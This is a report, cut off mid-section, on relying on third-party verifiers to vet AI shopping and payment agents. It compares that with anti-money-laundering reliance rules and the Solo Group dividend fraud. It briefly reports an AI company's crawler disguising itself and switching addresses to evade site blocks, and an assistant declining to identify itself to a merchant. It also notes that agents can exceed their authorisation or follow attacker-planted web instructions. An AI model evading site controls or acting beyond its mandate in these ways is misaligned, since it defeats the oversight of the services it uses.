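# Relying on third parties to vet AI agents: the risks, and what anti-money-laundering cases show

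## What vetting an AI agent means and who relies on it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as buying, paying or filing, rather than only answering questions. Vetting an agent means checking who runs it, what its user authorised, what it can do and how it behaves, both before it gets access and while it has it. A firm can do all of this itself or rely on a verifier, another organisation that checks the agent and issues an attestation, such as a signed credential, a certificate or an audit report. A firm that grants access based on an attestation is called the relying firm. Banks have worked this way with their customers for decades under anti-money-laundering (AML) law, which requires them to find out who their customers are and sets conditions for relying on another firm's checks.

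### One purchase and its parties

In January 2026, Mastercard announced Australia's first authenticated purchases by AI agents on its network (Mastercard, 2026). In one of them, an agent bought cinema tickets from Event Cinemas with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. The user was the cardholder, who consented to the purchase. The model developer was Maincode, an Australian company whose language model Matilda completed the transaction. Event Cinemas was the merchant, Commonwealth Bank issued the card, IPSI processed the payment, and Mastercard acted as verifier by authenticating the agent. The agent operator is the organisation that runs the agent and can switch it off. Mastercard named no separate company in that role. The same firm can both build the model and run the agent, though often two firms share the work.

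Every party to that sale knew in advance that an agent would be involved. Commonwealth Bank said its part took place in "early, controlled trials". Suppose the same agent then tries to buy seats from a small theatre that has never heard of it. The theatre receives a request over the web and has to decide whether to sell.

The theatre may not know that software is asking. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, notes that some agents sign their traffic while others work inside the user's own browser, where the service may see the same cookies and account details that the person would have sent. He advises treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human pressed the button. Vetting therefore reaches only agents that declare themselves. For the rest, the theatre can fall back on its own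 safeguards, such as a cap on seats per order or a fresh confirmation from the cardholder.

### Four questions

If the agent does declare itself, the theatre will want to know who runs it, so that there is someone to hold to account. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that behaviour cannot serve as an identity signal, because the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs, and that authentication has to rest on cryptographic credentials that tie the running program to a person or organisation. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), found no widely trusted issuer to make them meaningful on the open web. A sound credential can also have a false name behind it. Stephen T, a fraud specialist, warns in *Response to Consultation* of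 agents that pass verification although the person supposedly accountable for them does not exist. He was writing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

Another thing to check is what the user authorised: which purchase, up to what price, and until when. Verifying the operator does not settle this, since a legitimate agent can exceed its instructions. Nor is a valid permission enough, because an unregistered or compromised program can misuse it, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking delegated powers. The theatre gets little help from the law, as there is generally no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026).

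An AI agent can act with a customer's authorisation without identifying itself or its operator to the merchant, as a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that logged in to Amazon customers' accounts and shopped at their direction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had already told Perplexity its AI products were not welcome, and that Perplexity declined to send the identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a district court granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, finding that access without Amazon's own authorisation was unlawful even if its users had permitted it. In August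 an appeals court vacated the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win on that claim.

Capability is a separate matter, covering which model the agent uses, which tools it can call, and what it could do if it tried. Much of the available evidence comes from the agent's own side. In one common protocol, agents publish a description of their skills called an Agent Card, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, classes these cards as "fundamentally self-claims". Independent tests provide better evidence, but they have limits. Reid and colleagues note that a single example proves an agent has a capability, while proving that it lacks one would take exhaustive testing, possibly against a party with reason to hide it. An agent that can sign transactions may also have no mandate to sign a particular one, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) includes this distinction between ability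 and permission in its list of checks.

Nobody can fully check in advance how an agent will behave after admission. Reid and colleagues separate capability from propensity, meaning what an agent is inclined to do under the conditions it meets in use, and they warn that propensity tests become outdated as those conditions change. A well-known operator is no guarantee of good behaviour either. Cloudflare, which filters traffic between websites and their visitors, had Perplexity's crawler on its list of verified bots. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Cloudflare reported 20 to 25 million daily requests from Perplexity's declared crawler and a further 3 to 6 million from an undeclared one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and switched network addresses when sites blocked it. Cloudflare then took Perplexity off the verified list,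 as Search Engine Journal reported. Perplexity disputes the account, and a crawler that reads pages is simpler than an agent that spends money. But if Cloudflare's account is right, the listing correctly identified the operator without showing how the rest of its traffic would behave.

### Outsourcing, reliance and certification

When the theatre relies on a verifier for any of this, it matters a lot whose procedures the verifier follows and who pays for the work.

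In outsourcing, a firm pays a provider to make the checks on its behalf, under the firm's own procedures and control. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe such an arrangement at Cloudflare, where the merchant sets the rules for agents on its site and Cloudflare tests each request against them. Other services fit this definition less clearly. PYMNTS's *Worldpay and Trulioo Partner on Know Your Agent for Merchants* describes a framework that the payment processor Worldpay offers its merchants. The framework comes from Trulioo, an identity-checking company, and validates the consumer's intent and the authority granted to the agent. The procedures are Trulioo's. A merchant that receives only a yes or a no controls very little of the check, even if the contract calls the service outsourcing.

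Reliance means using checks that another firm made for its own purposes and under its own procedures. Visa and Mastercard register shopping agents for their own payment programmes and list them in directories. If the theatre admits an agent because it appears in one of those directories, the theatre is relying on the card network. Their interests only partly overlap, because a card network mostly wants payments that nobody disputes, while a theatre may care more about keeping out agents that buy up the front rows for resale.

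In certification, a verifier issues a statement that anyone may rely on, and the party being checked usually pays for it. For example, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, accredited auditors assess an organisation and certify its management system. An agent's operator can then show the certificate to every merchant it deals with. But the standard does not certify how any particular agent behaves, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. From the certificate, the theatre would learn that the operator has well-organised procedures, but nothing about the agent requesting seats.

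These arrangements often stack up into a chain of reliance, in which a firm relies on a verifier that itself relied on someone else's checks. The theatre depends on Cloudflare. Cloudflare verifies the agent's signature with a key from a card network's directory, and the entry in that directory is only as good as the network's enquiries when the agent registered. The steps that Lohe and Allen list confirm that the signature matches a listed key, that it is recent, that nobody has copied it from an earlier request, and that the agent has declared whether it is browsing or paying. No step looks again at the company behind the key. (Engineers also speak of a delegation chain, which is something else: the passing of authority from a user through one agent to another. A single purchase can involve both.)

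Layered verification puts several checks on the same agent, each covering something the others don't. The other checks can still catch a mistake in one of them, whereas in a chain a mistake at the start passes to everyone further along. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose agent sorts out payments that have gone wrong. The vendor's tests show that the agent can handle the task. The bank's own rules forbid it to move money. A credential lets the payments platform confirm which agent is calling and what the bank has cleared it to do. When the agent attempts a transfer anyway, a separate control blocks and logs the attempt.

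### Why firms share checks

The main reason to share a verifier is that it reduces the number of checks. If 50 platforms each vet the same 200 agents, they make 10,000 checks. If one verifier vets the agents and the platforms accept its findings, it makes 200. Each platform should also vet the verifier, which adds 50 more. The gap widens if attestations expire quickly, as they probably must for agents. The two sample attestations drafted by Hsu and colleagues lapse after a month, or sooner if something material changes. On a monthly cycle, separate vetting takes 120,000 checks a year and shared vetting takes 2,400, plus the platforms' oversight of the verifier.

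Banks had the same problem with one another. Around 2014, the 7,000 banks that handled payments for each other over the Swift messaging network had about 1.3 million such relationships, and each one required the banks to exchange documents, often every year (Flanagan 2014, *Swift Launches KYC Registry*). Swift responded by creating a registry to which each bank submits its information once. Swift reviews the information, and the bank chooses which counterparties to share it with. More than 7,000 institutions now use the registry, according to Swift's *The KYC Registry*.

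Sharing one check among many platforms changes how the risk is distributed as well as the cost. Suppose every check lets a bad agent through 1% of the time. If 50 platforms each run their own check, a bad agent that tries them all has about a 40% chance of getting into at least one, but it will almost never get into more than three. If the platforms share one check, the agent has only a 1% chance of getting in, but when it does, it gets into all 50. The agent gets into half a platform on average in both cases, but the shared verifier is a single point of failure, a component whose failure exposes everyone who depends on it. This calculation makes separate checking look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that the 50 platforms make independent mistakes, and platforms that buy the same tools won't. It also assumes that a shared check is no better than a separate one, although a shared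 verifier with the same total budget could spend 50 times as much on each agent. Whether it would do so depends on who pays it and what it loses when it is wrong.

### The comparison with bank customer checks

Customer due diligence (CDD), commonly called "know your customer" (KYC), is the anti-money-laundering (AML) duty to identify a customer and its real owners, learn the purpose of the relationship and monitor it. The international standard is the Recommendations (2012) of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that last updated them in June 2026. Each country writes them into its own law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how an American bank checks a company that asks for a loan. The bank looks the company up in the state registry, finds out who manages it and contacts those people to confirm that the person requesting the loan may act for the company.

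People who want similar checks for software have adapted the phrase to "know your agent". The World Economic Forum (2026) introduced a framework under that name, writing, "We've solved a version of this problem before." The term has no settled scope. Hsu and colleagues use it only for identity and delegated authority and treat reliability separately, while *Agent-to-Agent Finance* also includes capability and recourse, meaning who can pause an agent or undo what it did.

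Anti-money-laundering is worth studying because banks and brokers have relied on one another's customer checks for decades, under rules that set out who answers to the regulator when one of those checks was bad. Regulators have also often published what they found when the checks failed, including which firm had relied on whom and what it had neglected to ask, while agent vetting has no comparable record yet.

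The comparison is weakest on stability. A person's identity hardly changes. Companies change owners and directors, sometimes to hide something, which is partly why monitoring exists, but these changes usually take a while and leave paperwork. An agent's operator can replace its model, tools and instructions overnight under the same name and credential. Hsu and colleagues observe that an agent can exceed its limits in this way without anyone at the institution deciding that it should. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, also notes that credentials are static while the agent's state keeps changing. Stephen T thinks the answer to whether an agent is still trustworthy "decays in seconds rather than review cycles", and wants firms to recheck its standing at or near the moment it acts.

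Even an agent that nobody has altered differs from a bank customer. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) stress that identical prompts can yield different outputs, and that customer checks assume a human explicitly approves each transaction. Bank checks also look mainly for dishonest customers, but an agent with an honest operator and an honest user can still misread an instruction or follow instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page.

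Engineers have begun to narrow the first of these gaps. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's model, approved tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with a trusted configuration while it runs. In the project's experiments, this stopped every attempt to swap the model or rewrite the prompt. A match establishes that the agent is still the one the verifier approved, but not what it will do with the next customer's instructions.

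## How anti-money-laundering rules divide responsibility

Under the international standard, a bank that accepts another firm's customer check is responsible to the regulator if the check turns out to be faulty. The EU and Jersey follow that standard. US rules are the main counter-example because they excuse the bank in some circumstances. All of these regimes also limit which checks a firm may rely on, and from whom.

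### What a firm may take on trust

The international rule is Recommendation 17 of the FATF standards, which FATF's Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, publishes with its official interpretive note as *Recommendation 17*. FATF lets each country decide whether to allow reliance at all. Where a country does, a financial institution may rely on a third party for three parts of customer due diligence. Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020) lists two of them as verifying the customer's identity against reliable, independent sources and identifying the beneficial owner, meaning the person who really owns or controls the customer. The third is understanding what the relationship is for. Ongoing monitoring is not among the three, so a bank that relies on another firm to identify a customer must still do its own monitoring of the customer's activity.

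Suppose a broker's new customer is a family-owned shipping company, and the company's bank of ten years has already inspected the owners' passports and the company's registration papers. Recommendation 17 lets the broker rely on the bank's checks instead of repeating them, on certain conditions. The broker must immediately obtain the necessary information, such as who owns the company and why it wants the account. It must take adequate steps to satisfy itself that the bank will supply copies of the documents on request and without delay. It must also satisfy itself that a regulator supervises the bank's customer checks and record-keeping, and that the bank has measures in place to comply. Governments should also consider country risk when they decide where acceptable third parties may be based.

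The condition about information is easy to underrate. The broker relies on the bank for proof of who the owners are, but it learns their names on the first day, so it can screen them against sanctions lists and notice if money starts going to someone unexpected. By contrast, a merchant that admits an AI agent on a valid signature may have proof of the key but almost no information about the company that holds it.

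Under the supervision condition, FATF counts as third parties only financial institutions and certain other businesses and professions, such as lawyers and accountants, that are supervised or monitored for AML purposes. A company that only checks identities does not qualify, however good it is. The broker cannot inspect the bank's files whenever it likes, but the bank's regulator can. Merchants relying on agent verifiers under a similar rule would get the same benefit only if a regulator inspected how the verifiers vet agents.

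FATF lets regulators relax the conditions when the third party belongs to the same financial group. If the group applies adequate customer checks and AML programmes everywhere, and an authority supervises them at group level, regulators may treat the conditions on documents and supervision as met. They may also drop the condition about country risk if the group's policies adequately address that risk.

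FATF states that "the ultimate responsibility for CDD measures remains with" the institution that relied on the third party. Suppose the bank never noticed that the shipping company's real owner was a sanctioned businessman using his cousin's name. The broker's own due diligence was then inadequate, and the broker has to account for it to its regulator. Whether the broker could sue the bank for its losses depends on contract and private law, not on this rule.

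### Reliance or outsourcing

Recommendation 17 covers reliance on third parties but not outsourcing, so a firm needs to know which arrangement it has. FATF's Interpretive Note distinguishes the two by whose procedures the checker follows and who controls the work. According to the note, a third party in a reliance arrangement also usually has its own relationship with the customer, independent of the one the relying firm is about to form.

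If the broker uses the checks done by the shipping company's bank, that is clearly reliance, because the bank checked the company for its own purposes long before the broker was involved. If the broker instead hired a contractor to collect and inspect the passports using the broker's manual, that would be outsourcing. The contractor would not need its own regulator, since the broker is supposed to control its work.

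Under FATF's scheme, a public authority supervises the checker in reliance, while the firm itself does so in outsourcing. A firm therefore cannot hand its checks to a company that follows its own procedures and that nobody inspects, though it can buy data from such a company and weigh it as evidence. Many commercial checking services, like the Trulioo framework that Worldpay offers to merchants, are hard to fit into these categories. A client that cannot change the procedure and never tests the results has little of the control that FATF has in mind, whatever the contract calls the service.

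### The EU rules from July 2027

The EU will soon put both arrangements into a single law. Until now, its AML rules have been directives, which each member state turns into national law. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) describes the result as fragmented rules with supervisory gaps. The new regime takes effect on 10 July 2027. Its main text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), applies directly to "obliged entities", the banks, lawyers, notaries and other firms that have AML duties.

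Under Articles 48 and 49, an obliged entity may rely on another for the same three parts of due diligence that FATF allows. The firm it relies on must apply the Regulation's requirements on customer checks and record-keeping, or equivalent ones if it is outside the EU, and a supervisor must enforce these requirements in line with EU standards. An obliged entity may not rely on firms in countries that the EU has identified as posing a particular money-laundering risk. However, an EU firm may rely on its own branches and subsidiaries there if the whole group meets the EU's standards and a supervisor oversees this at group level.

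The two firms need a written agreement on how the information and documents will pass between them, or an internal procedure if they belong to the same group. On request, the firm relied upon must supply copies of the information it collected to identify the customer, the documents or other sources it used to verify that information, and whatever it learned about the purpose of the relationship. It must do this without delay, and within five working days at the latest. As drafted, the five-day limit also covers the information the relying firm needs at the start. That looks looser than FATF's "immediately", although a broker that opened the shipping company's account before the information arrived would be taking an obvious risk.

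A firm that relies on another firm's checks keeps ultimate responsibility for them. According to the preamble to the Regulation, the firm relied upon also keeps its own duties, including reporting suspicious transactions and retaining records. In the shipping example, the bank is responsible for how it handled its own customer, and the broker is responsible for accepting the same company on the bank's word, so one bad check can lead to penalties for both.

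Under Article 18, a firm may outsource AML tasks to a service provider, which need not have AML duties of its own, but the firm must notify its supervisor before the work starts. The law then treats the provider as part of the firm, and the firm "shall remain fully liable" for anything the provider does or fails to do in connection with the task. The firm must check beforehand that the provider is sufficiently qualified, put the terms in writing, and make sure that the provider and any subcontractor apply the firm's own policies. It must then carry out regular checks, more often for more critical tasks. Supervisors must also be able to retrace how the firm complied.

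For each outsourced task, the firm must also be able to show its supervisor that it understands why and how the provider does the work, and that the work reduces the firm's particular risks. This would be a problem for many buyers of automated checks. A bank that buys a service which returns only "pass" or "fail" and keeps its method secret could be unable to meet the requirement, even with an excellent record of correct results.

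Article 18 also lists six tasks that a firm may not outsource "under any circumstances":

- proposing and approving the firm's overall assessment of its money-laundering risks;
- approving its internal policies, procedures and controls;
- deciding a customer's risk profile;
- deciding whether to take on a customer or carry out a one-off transaction;
- reporting suspicious activity, and certain transactions above set thresholds, to the authorities;
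- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions.

The rule has exceptions. A firm may pass the reporting task to another obliged entity in the same group and the same member state. With their supervisor's approval, some investment funds, which may have no staff to do the work, can hand over the reporting as well as the decisions about how risky a customer is and whether to accept them. For an ordinary bank, though, a provider can gather documents, compare faces with passports and flag odd payments, while the bank sets the rules and decides about the customer. An equivalent rule for AI agents would let a merchant buy evidence about an agent from a verifier, but the merchant would still decide how risky the agent was and whether to let it in.

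### What the EU has not settled yet

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must issue detailed guidelines on reliance and outsourcing. The reliance guidelines must cover the conditions under which a firm may accept information that another firm collected, including remotely, and what each firm is responsible for. The outsourcing guidelines must cover how firms set up and monitor outsourcing, including further outsourcing by the provider, and which functions count as critical. Both must also explain how supervisors will approach these arrangements.

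The reliance guidelines could close a gap concerning chains of reliance. Article 18 covers subcontracting and requires every subcontractor to follow the original firm's policies, but Articles 48 and 49 do not mention the case in which the bank vouching for the shipping company had itself relied on a law firm. Such a chain seems possible, because the bank must apply the Regulation's customer checks and may meet part of that duty by relying on someone else. But the bank would have to produce the documents within five working days, which is harder if it never held them.

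AMLA has until 10 July 2027, the day the new regime takes effect, to issue its guidelines on reliance and on outsourcing, so firms may have to negotiate their written agreements before they know what AMLA expects to see in them. Searches in early December 2026 found no draft of either set. On 3 June 2026, AMLA (2026) published draft guidelines on monitoring customers for comment. The final version came out on 2 December, together with guidelines on how firms assess their own risks, according to Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*. If the reliance and outsourcing guidelines take as long, drafts would have to appear by about 10 January 2027 to be final on time. They could be late, since AMLA missed the Regulation's 10 July 2026 deadline for the risk-assessment guidelines by almost five months.

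The guidelines that AMLA has finished already affect firms that share checks. The monitoring guidelines matter because a relying firm cannot pass on its duty to monitor customers. If the shipping company's owners sell half of it to a stranger, the broker has to find out, however thorough the bank's original check was. The risk assessment guidelines will require firms to show how their controls actually reduce their money-laundering risk, as Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment* reports. A broker that has never looked at how the bank checks its customers would struggle to show this for the checks it relies on.

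Banks also have new guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which in September 2026 replaced its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing with broader ones on third-party risk. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidelines also cover other services that outside companies provide, and gives as background the financial sector's growing dependence on a small number of providers. This dependence is another example of a single point of failure, which AML rules on reliance barely address. They require each firm to look at its own verifier, but not to check how many other firms use the same one.

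### Stricter versions in the UK and Jersey

In the UK, regulation 39(7) and (8) of the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 allows a firm to make customer checks through an agent or an outsourcing provider, provided that their arrangement leaves the firm liable for any failure. JMLSG (2025), the guidance that the UK financial industry's Joint Money Laundering Steering Group writes for firms, adds that a firm regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority cannot contract out of its regulatory responsibilities. A clause in which the provider accepts all the blame might help the firm recover money, but it wouldn't change whom the regulator pursues.

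The group also warns that outsourcing can add risk, for example when the provider works in a country with weaker AML rules. It expects firms to assess that risk, record the assessment and keep monitoring the risk. If local rules would lead to a lower standard than the UK's, the firm must follow the UK's. If staff at a foreign call centre become suspicious about a UK account, their suspicions must still reach the firm's own reporting officer in the UK.

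Jersey has a large trust and company administration business, in which several firms often deal with the same customer. Its regulator, the Jersey Financial Services Commission, sets six conditions for reliance, which the consultancy Comsure reproduces in *JFSC publish information and guidance on its OBLIGED PERSONS RELIANCE “Thematic” findings* (2023). The firm relied upon must consent, and it must have checked the customer in the course of its own business with them. It must give adequate written assurance that it applied the identification measures in full and keeps the evidence, and further assurance that it will continue to keep the evidence and supply it on request. The relying firm must obtain the identifying information immediately and assess the risk of relying on the other firm.

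The regulator's summary of these conditions also includes a sentence that the EU's rules lack: "There should be no chain of reliance." Longer chains make it less likely that a broker can get a customer's file. Suppose each firm that promises to produce the file can do so 95% of the time. If the broker's request has to pass through three such firms, instead of going directly to the one with the file, the broker gets it only about 86% of the time. The broker would also have assurances only from the nearest firm, which never saw the passports. A ban on chains means that whoever vouches for the customer has done the checks and can answer questions about them.

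Jersey has also inspected how firms follow these rules. *Anti Money Laundering* (2020), by the law firm Appleby, describes a review that ran from the third quarter of 2019 to the first quarter of 2020 and produced 54 findings. Some firms had accepted assurance certificates that contained too little information for them to meet their own obligations. Some tested the firms they relied on without adequately examining how those firms identified customers. Some tests raised red flags, but there was no evidence that anyone followed them up. Boards often failed to record what they had discussed or decided about reliance.

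The weakness was in how the relying firms oversaw the firms that vouched for their customers, even though the relying firms knew they remained responsible and had the right to ask questions. However, a count of findings is not a failure rate, and the inspectors were looking for compliance problems rather than launderers.

### The American exception

The US rule is narrower. It covers a bank's customer identification program, the written procedures for collecting and verifying a new customer's identifying details, keeping records, checking government lists and notifying the customer. Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the online text of the federal regulation as of July 2026, a bank may rely on another financial institution for any of these procedures if the two share the customer and the reliance is "reasonable under the circumstances". A federal financial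 regulator must oversee the other institution, which must also have a duty to run an AML programme. The other institution must sign a contract that requires it to certify every year that it has implemented that programme and will perform the agreed parts of the bank's procedures.

The regulation does not say who is responsible if the other institution gets a check wrong. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* comes closer. It collects staff answers from 2004 and 2005 by the Treasury, its financial crime bureau FinCEN and the federal banking agencies. One answer covers a mortgage broker or car dealer that identifies borrowers as a bank's agent. The staff wrote that, in contrast to the reliance provision, "the bank is ultimately responsible for its agent's compliance". The natural reading is that a bank which meets the conditions for reliance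 is not ultimately responsible for the other institution's failure to do its part. The regulation does not explicitly promise that the bank will not be held responsible, though people sometimes describe the rule that way, and the staff did not say how far the implied protection extends.

The same guidance includes an example in which two banks issue a credit card together. One approves the applications and issues the card, and the other acts as its agent and shares the revenue. If the issuing bank uses the second bank as an agent to identify cardholders, it remains responsible for what the agent does. It may instead rely on the second bank under the reliance provision if it meets the conditions, including that the cardholder is a customer of both. Even if the same people would inspect the same documents, responsibility for a mistake depends on which arrangement the issuing bank chooses, so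 it has a good reason to choose reliance. Under the EU's rules, it would not have this incentive because it would stay responsible either way.

The American protection is limited even where it applies. A bank that relies on another institution only to verify identity must still keep the records, give the customer notice and check any list that the government has designated for this purpose. Its duties under other AML rules, such as reporting suspicious activity, do not change. The bank must also be able to show that its reliance was reasonable. The staff suggested that if another institution had verified a customer before the identification rule existed, the bank could review that institution's procedures to see whether they were adequate.

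US regulators are more relaxed about documents that governments issue. In their 2003 explanation of the rule, the US Treasury and the banking agencies confirmed that a bank which has verified a customer with a passport or driver's licence does not have to establish whether the document was validly issued, though it must take obvious signs of fraud into account. Some leniency was practical because banks had no official way to verify passport or taxpayer numbers. Regulators trust private credentials less. A bank may use a digital certificate as one way of verifying a customer, but the staff guidance makes the bank responsible for ensuring that the company behind the certificate authenticates people as carefully as the bank itself would. Most credentials for AI agents would be private.

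The table sets the regimes side by side, with reliance and outsourcing in separate rows because the responsibility can differ.

| Rule | Who may make the checks | What the firm using them must do | Who answers for a bad check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 17, reliance | A supervised financial institution or professional firm | Get the information at once, make sure documents are available on request, confirm supervision | The relying firm | CFATF |
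| EU Articles 48 and 49, reliance | Another supervised firm with AML duties | Sign a written agreement and get information and documents within 5 working days | The relying firm, while the other firm keeps its own duties | European Union |
| EU Article 18, outsourcing | A qualified provider | Notify the supervisor first, impose its own policies, run regular controls, keep the six tasks | The firm, in full | European Union |
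| UK regulation 39(7) and (8), outsourcing | An agent or provider | Make an arrangement that keeps the firm liable | The firm | JMLSG |
| Jersey, reliance | A supervised firm that consents and made the checks itself | Get information at once and written assurances, assess and test the other firm, avoid chains | The relying firm | Comsure and Appleby |
| US identification rule, reliance | A federally regulated institution that shares the customer | Sign a contract, get a certification every year, be able to show that reliance was reasonable | By implication, not the relying bank if it met the conditions | eCFR and FinCEN |
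| US identification rule, use of an agent | An agent such as a car dealer | Make sure the agent carries out the bank's programme | The bank | FinCEN |

### Should the relying firm stay responsible?

The case for leaving responsibility with the relying firm is mostly about incentives. Suppose the broker could spend €5,000 a year on examining the bank's work, by reading its procedures and sampling its files, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 3% to 1%. If a failure would cost the broker €500,000 in fines and repairs, the examination saves it €10,000 a year on average, which is more than the examination costs. If the law moved all responsibility to the bank, the examination would save the broker nothing, and a broker that cared only about its own costs would stop doing it, even though a failure would do as much harm as before.

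The problem could even grow if no relying firm cared how good a check was, because customers with something to hide would seek out the bank with the laxest checks and then use its approval at other firms. Firms that bore the consequences of a bad check would have a reason to stop relying on that bank. The same should be true for AI agents, because an operator that expects trouble with a careful verifier can apply to a careless one.

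The US approach is a partial safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it met stated conditions. Its effect on the broker's incentives depends on how regulators interpret "reasonable". If they accept a signed contract and this year's certificate as enough, the broker will file both and spend almost nothing on checking the quality of the bank's work. If they expect the broker to have read the bank's procedures and followed up warning signs, it will spend closer to the €5,000. In exchange, it gets some certainty that it won't be held responsible for a failure it could not reasonably have discovered.

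An obvious objection to leaving responsibility with the relying firm is that it brings back the duplication that sharing was supposed to remove. The law firm Appleby notes that repeating the same checks on the same customer adds no value if the first firm did them properly. In Jersey, though, the relying firm must still assess each customer's risk before deciding what identification it needs, investigate the other firm's measures, get the written assurance, test the other firm at regular intervals and document everything. Appleby concludes that reliance may spare customers duplicate requests without necessarily reducing the relying firm's work. It suggests that the remaining work may be why use of reliance in Jersey had fallen slightly since 2017, but it offers no figures that would rule out other explanations.

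The guess is plausible because most of the cost of overseeing another firm is fixed, however many customers the two share. If a customer check costs the broker €100 and overseeing the bank costs €5,000 a year, relying on the bank saves money only when it supplies more than 50 new customers a year. Keeping the relying firm responsible therefore discourages reliance where the overlap is small, and it pushes firms towards a few large verifiers that each cover many customers. That saves on oversight, but it also means more firms depend on each verifier.

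*The correlation of Financial Action Task Force recommendations* (Sultan, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 compliance officers from financial institutions and their regulators about using third parties and financial technology for customer checks. The officers described Recommendation 17 as restrictive, contradictory, time-consuming and seriously lacking in standardisation. They said it also restricted the use of modern financial technology and made it harder to open accounts digitally, bank internationally and reach people without bank accounts. The study recommends revising Recommendation 17 together with FATF's recommendations on new technologies and due diligence.

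Twenty-five interviews can show what compliance officers find difficult, but not how common the difficulties are. Because these officers do the extra work, they see the burden of every condition but have fewer chances to notice the bad customers it kept out. The study is therefore decent evidence that the rule is burdensome to follow, but only weak evidence on whether its benefits justify that burden.

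The complaint about a lack of standard forms and procedures can be addressed without changing who answers for a bad check. If every verifier described its checks in the same format, a relying firm could compare them quickly, and AMLA's guidelines could move the EU in that direction. The other complaint is about the restriction on technology companies, which probably comes mainly from the condition that the third party must itself be under AML supervision. Dropping that condition would be risky, because the supervisor's inspections are part of the reason to accept another firm's word. Neither complaint is a reason to release the relying firm from responsibility. The cost of oversight is a stronger reason, but it depends on how much checking regulators demand from a firm that remains responsible.

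In the Jersey cases, firms that bore the responsibility still accepted thin certificates and did not follow up on red flags, so responsibility on its own does not produce careful oversight. Presumably they thought that the bank or trust company they relied on was sound, or that nobody would check. But the regulator did check, and because the relying firms were responsible, it could hold them to account for neglecting their oversight, whether or not a launderer had got through. If the rules had moved responsibility entirely to the other firm, the regulator would have had no grounds to do this.

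The American protection depends on a federal regulator already overseeing the institution that made the check. The relying bank can be let off more easily because the authorities can pursue that institution instead. This is the more tempting model for people who want firms to share checks on AI agents, since it rewards reliance and limits what a careful firm can lose. But if it covered reliance on an agent verifier that answers to no regulator, nobody might be responsible for a bad check.

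## The Solo Group and six London brokers

Between 2013 and 2015, four Solo Group firms, all owned by Sanjay Shah, introduced hundreds of clients to six London brokers and supplied the clients' identity files. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had authorised all four firms, so on paper they were the kind of supervised institution whose customer checks a broker may rely on. The clients then appeared to trade tens of billions of pounds' worth of Danish and Belgian shares which, as far as the FCA could establish, they never owned. The FCA eventually fined all six: Arian, Mako, Sapien, Sunrise, TJM and Bastion. Arian had accepted the group's certificates for its clients, while Mako could not get them and had to collect the files itself.

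### How the scheme worked

When a Danish or Belgian company pays a dividend, it withholds part of the money as tax. A shareholder who lives abroad can sometimes reclaim that tax under a treaty between the two countries. The shareholder sends the tax authority a voucher from its custodian, the firm that holds the shares on its behalf. In the voucher, the custodian certifies that the shareholder owned the shares on the relevant date and received the dividend, and states the amounts paid and withheld. A tax authority that pays a refund based on the voucher is relying on the custodian's word.

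Some investors arrange for shares to pass briefly to an owner in a country with a favourable tax treaty, a practice called dividend arbitrage. The tax rebate depends on the shares actually changing hands. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Arian, the Solo Group's trades looked like dividend arbitrage. Just before a dividend, Solo's clients placed very large orders for shares, off public exchanges and within a closed group of Solo clients. They reversed the trades over the following days and weeks. The FCA found no evidence that the clients had owned the shares, or that Solo had held them or settled the trades, so it calls the trading "purported". The trades still gave the group a basis for arranging vouchers.

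Suppose a company pays a dividend of 100 kroner on a share and withholds 25 in tax. The real owner receives 75 and may have a claim to the rest. If a voucher states that a company in the Cayman Islands also held that share, the tax authority can refund 25 kroner that nobody withheld.

In 2014 and 2015, claimants used vouchers attributable to the Solo Group to try to reclaim about £899 million from Denmark and £188 million from Belgium. Denmark paid about £846 million (94%) and Belgium about £42 million (23%). The FCA does not explain why the percentages differed.

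The brokers' job was to match buyers with sellers. Across the six, the purported trades before each dividend came to between 15% and 61% of all the shares in the Danish companies concerned. The FCA considers these volumes implausible because anyone who holds more than 5% of a listed Danish or Belgian company has to disclose it. However, no broker saw all the trading. The FCA thinks it likely that Arian saw only one side of it because of how the scheme was designed.

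### One group in every role

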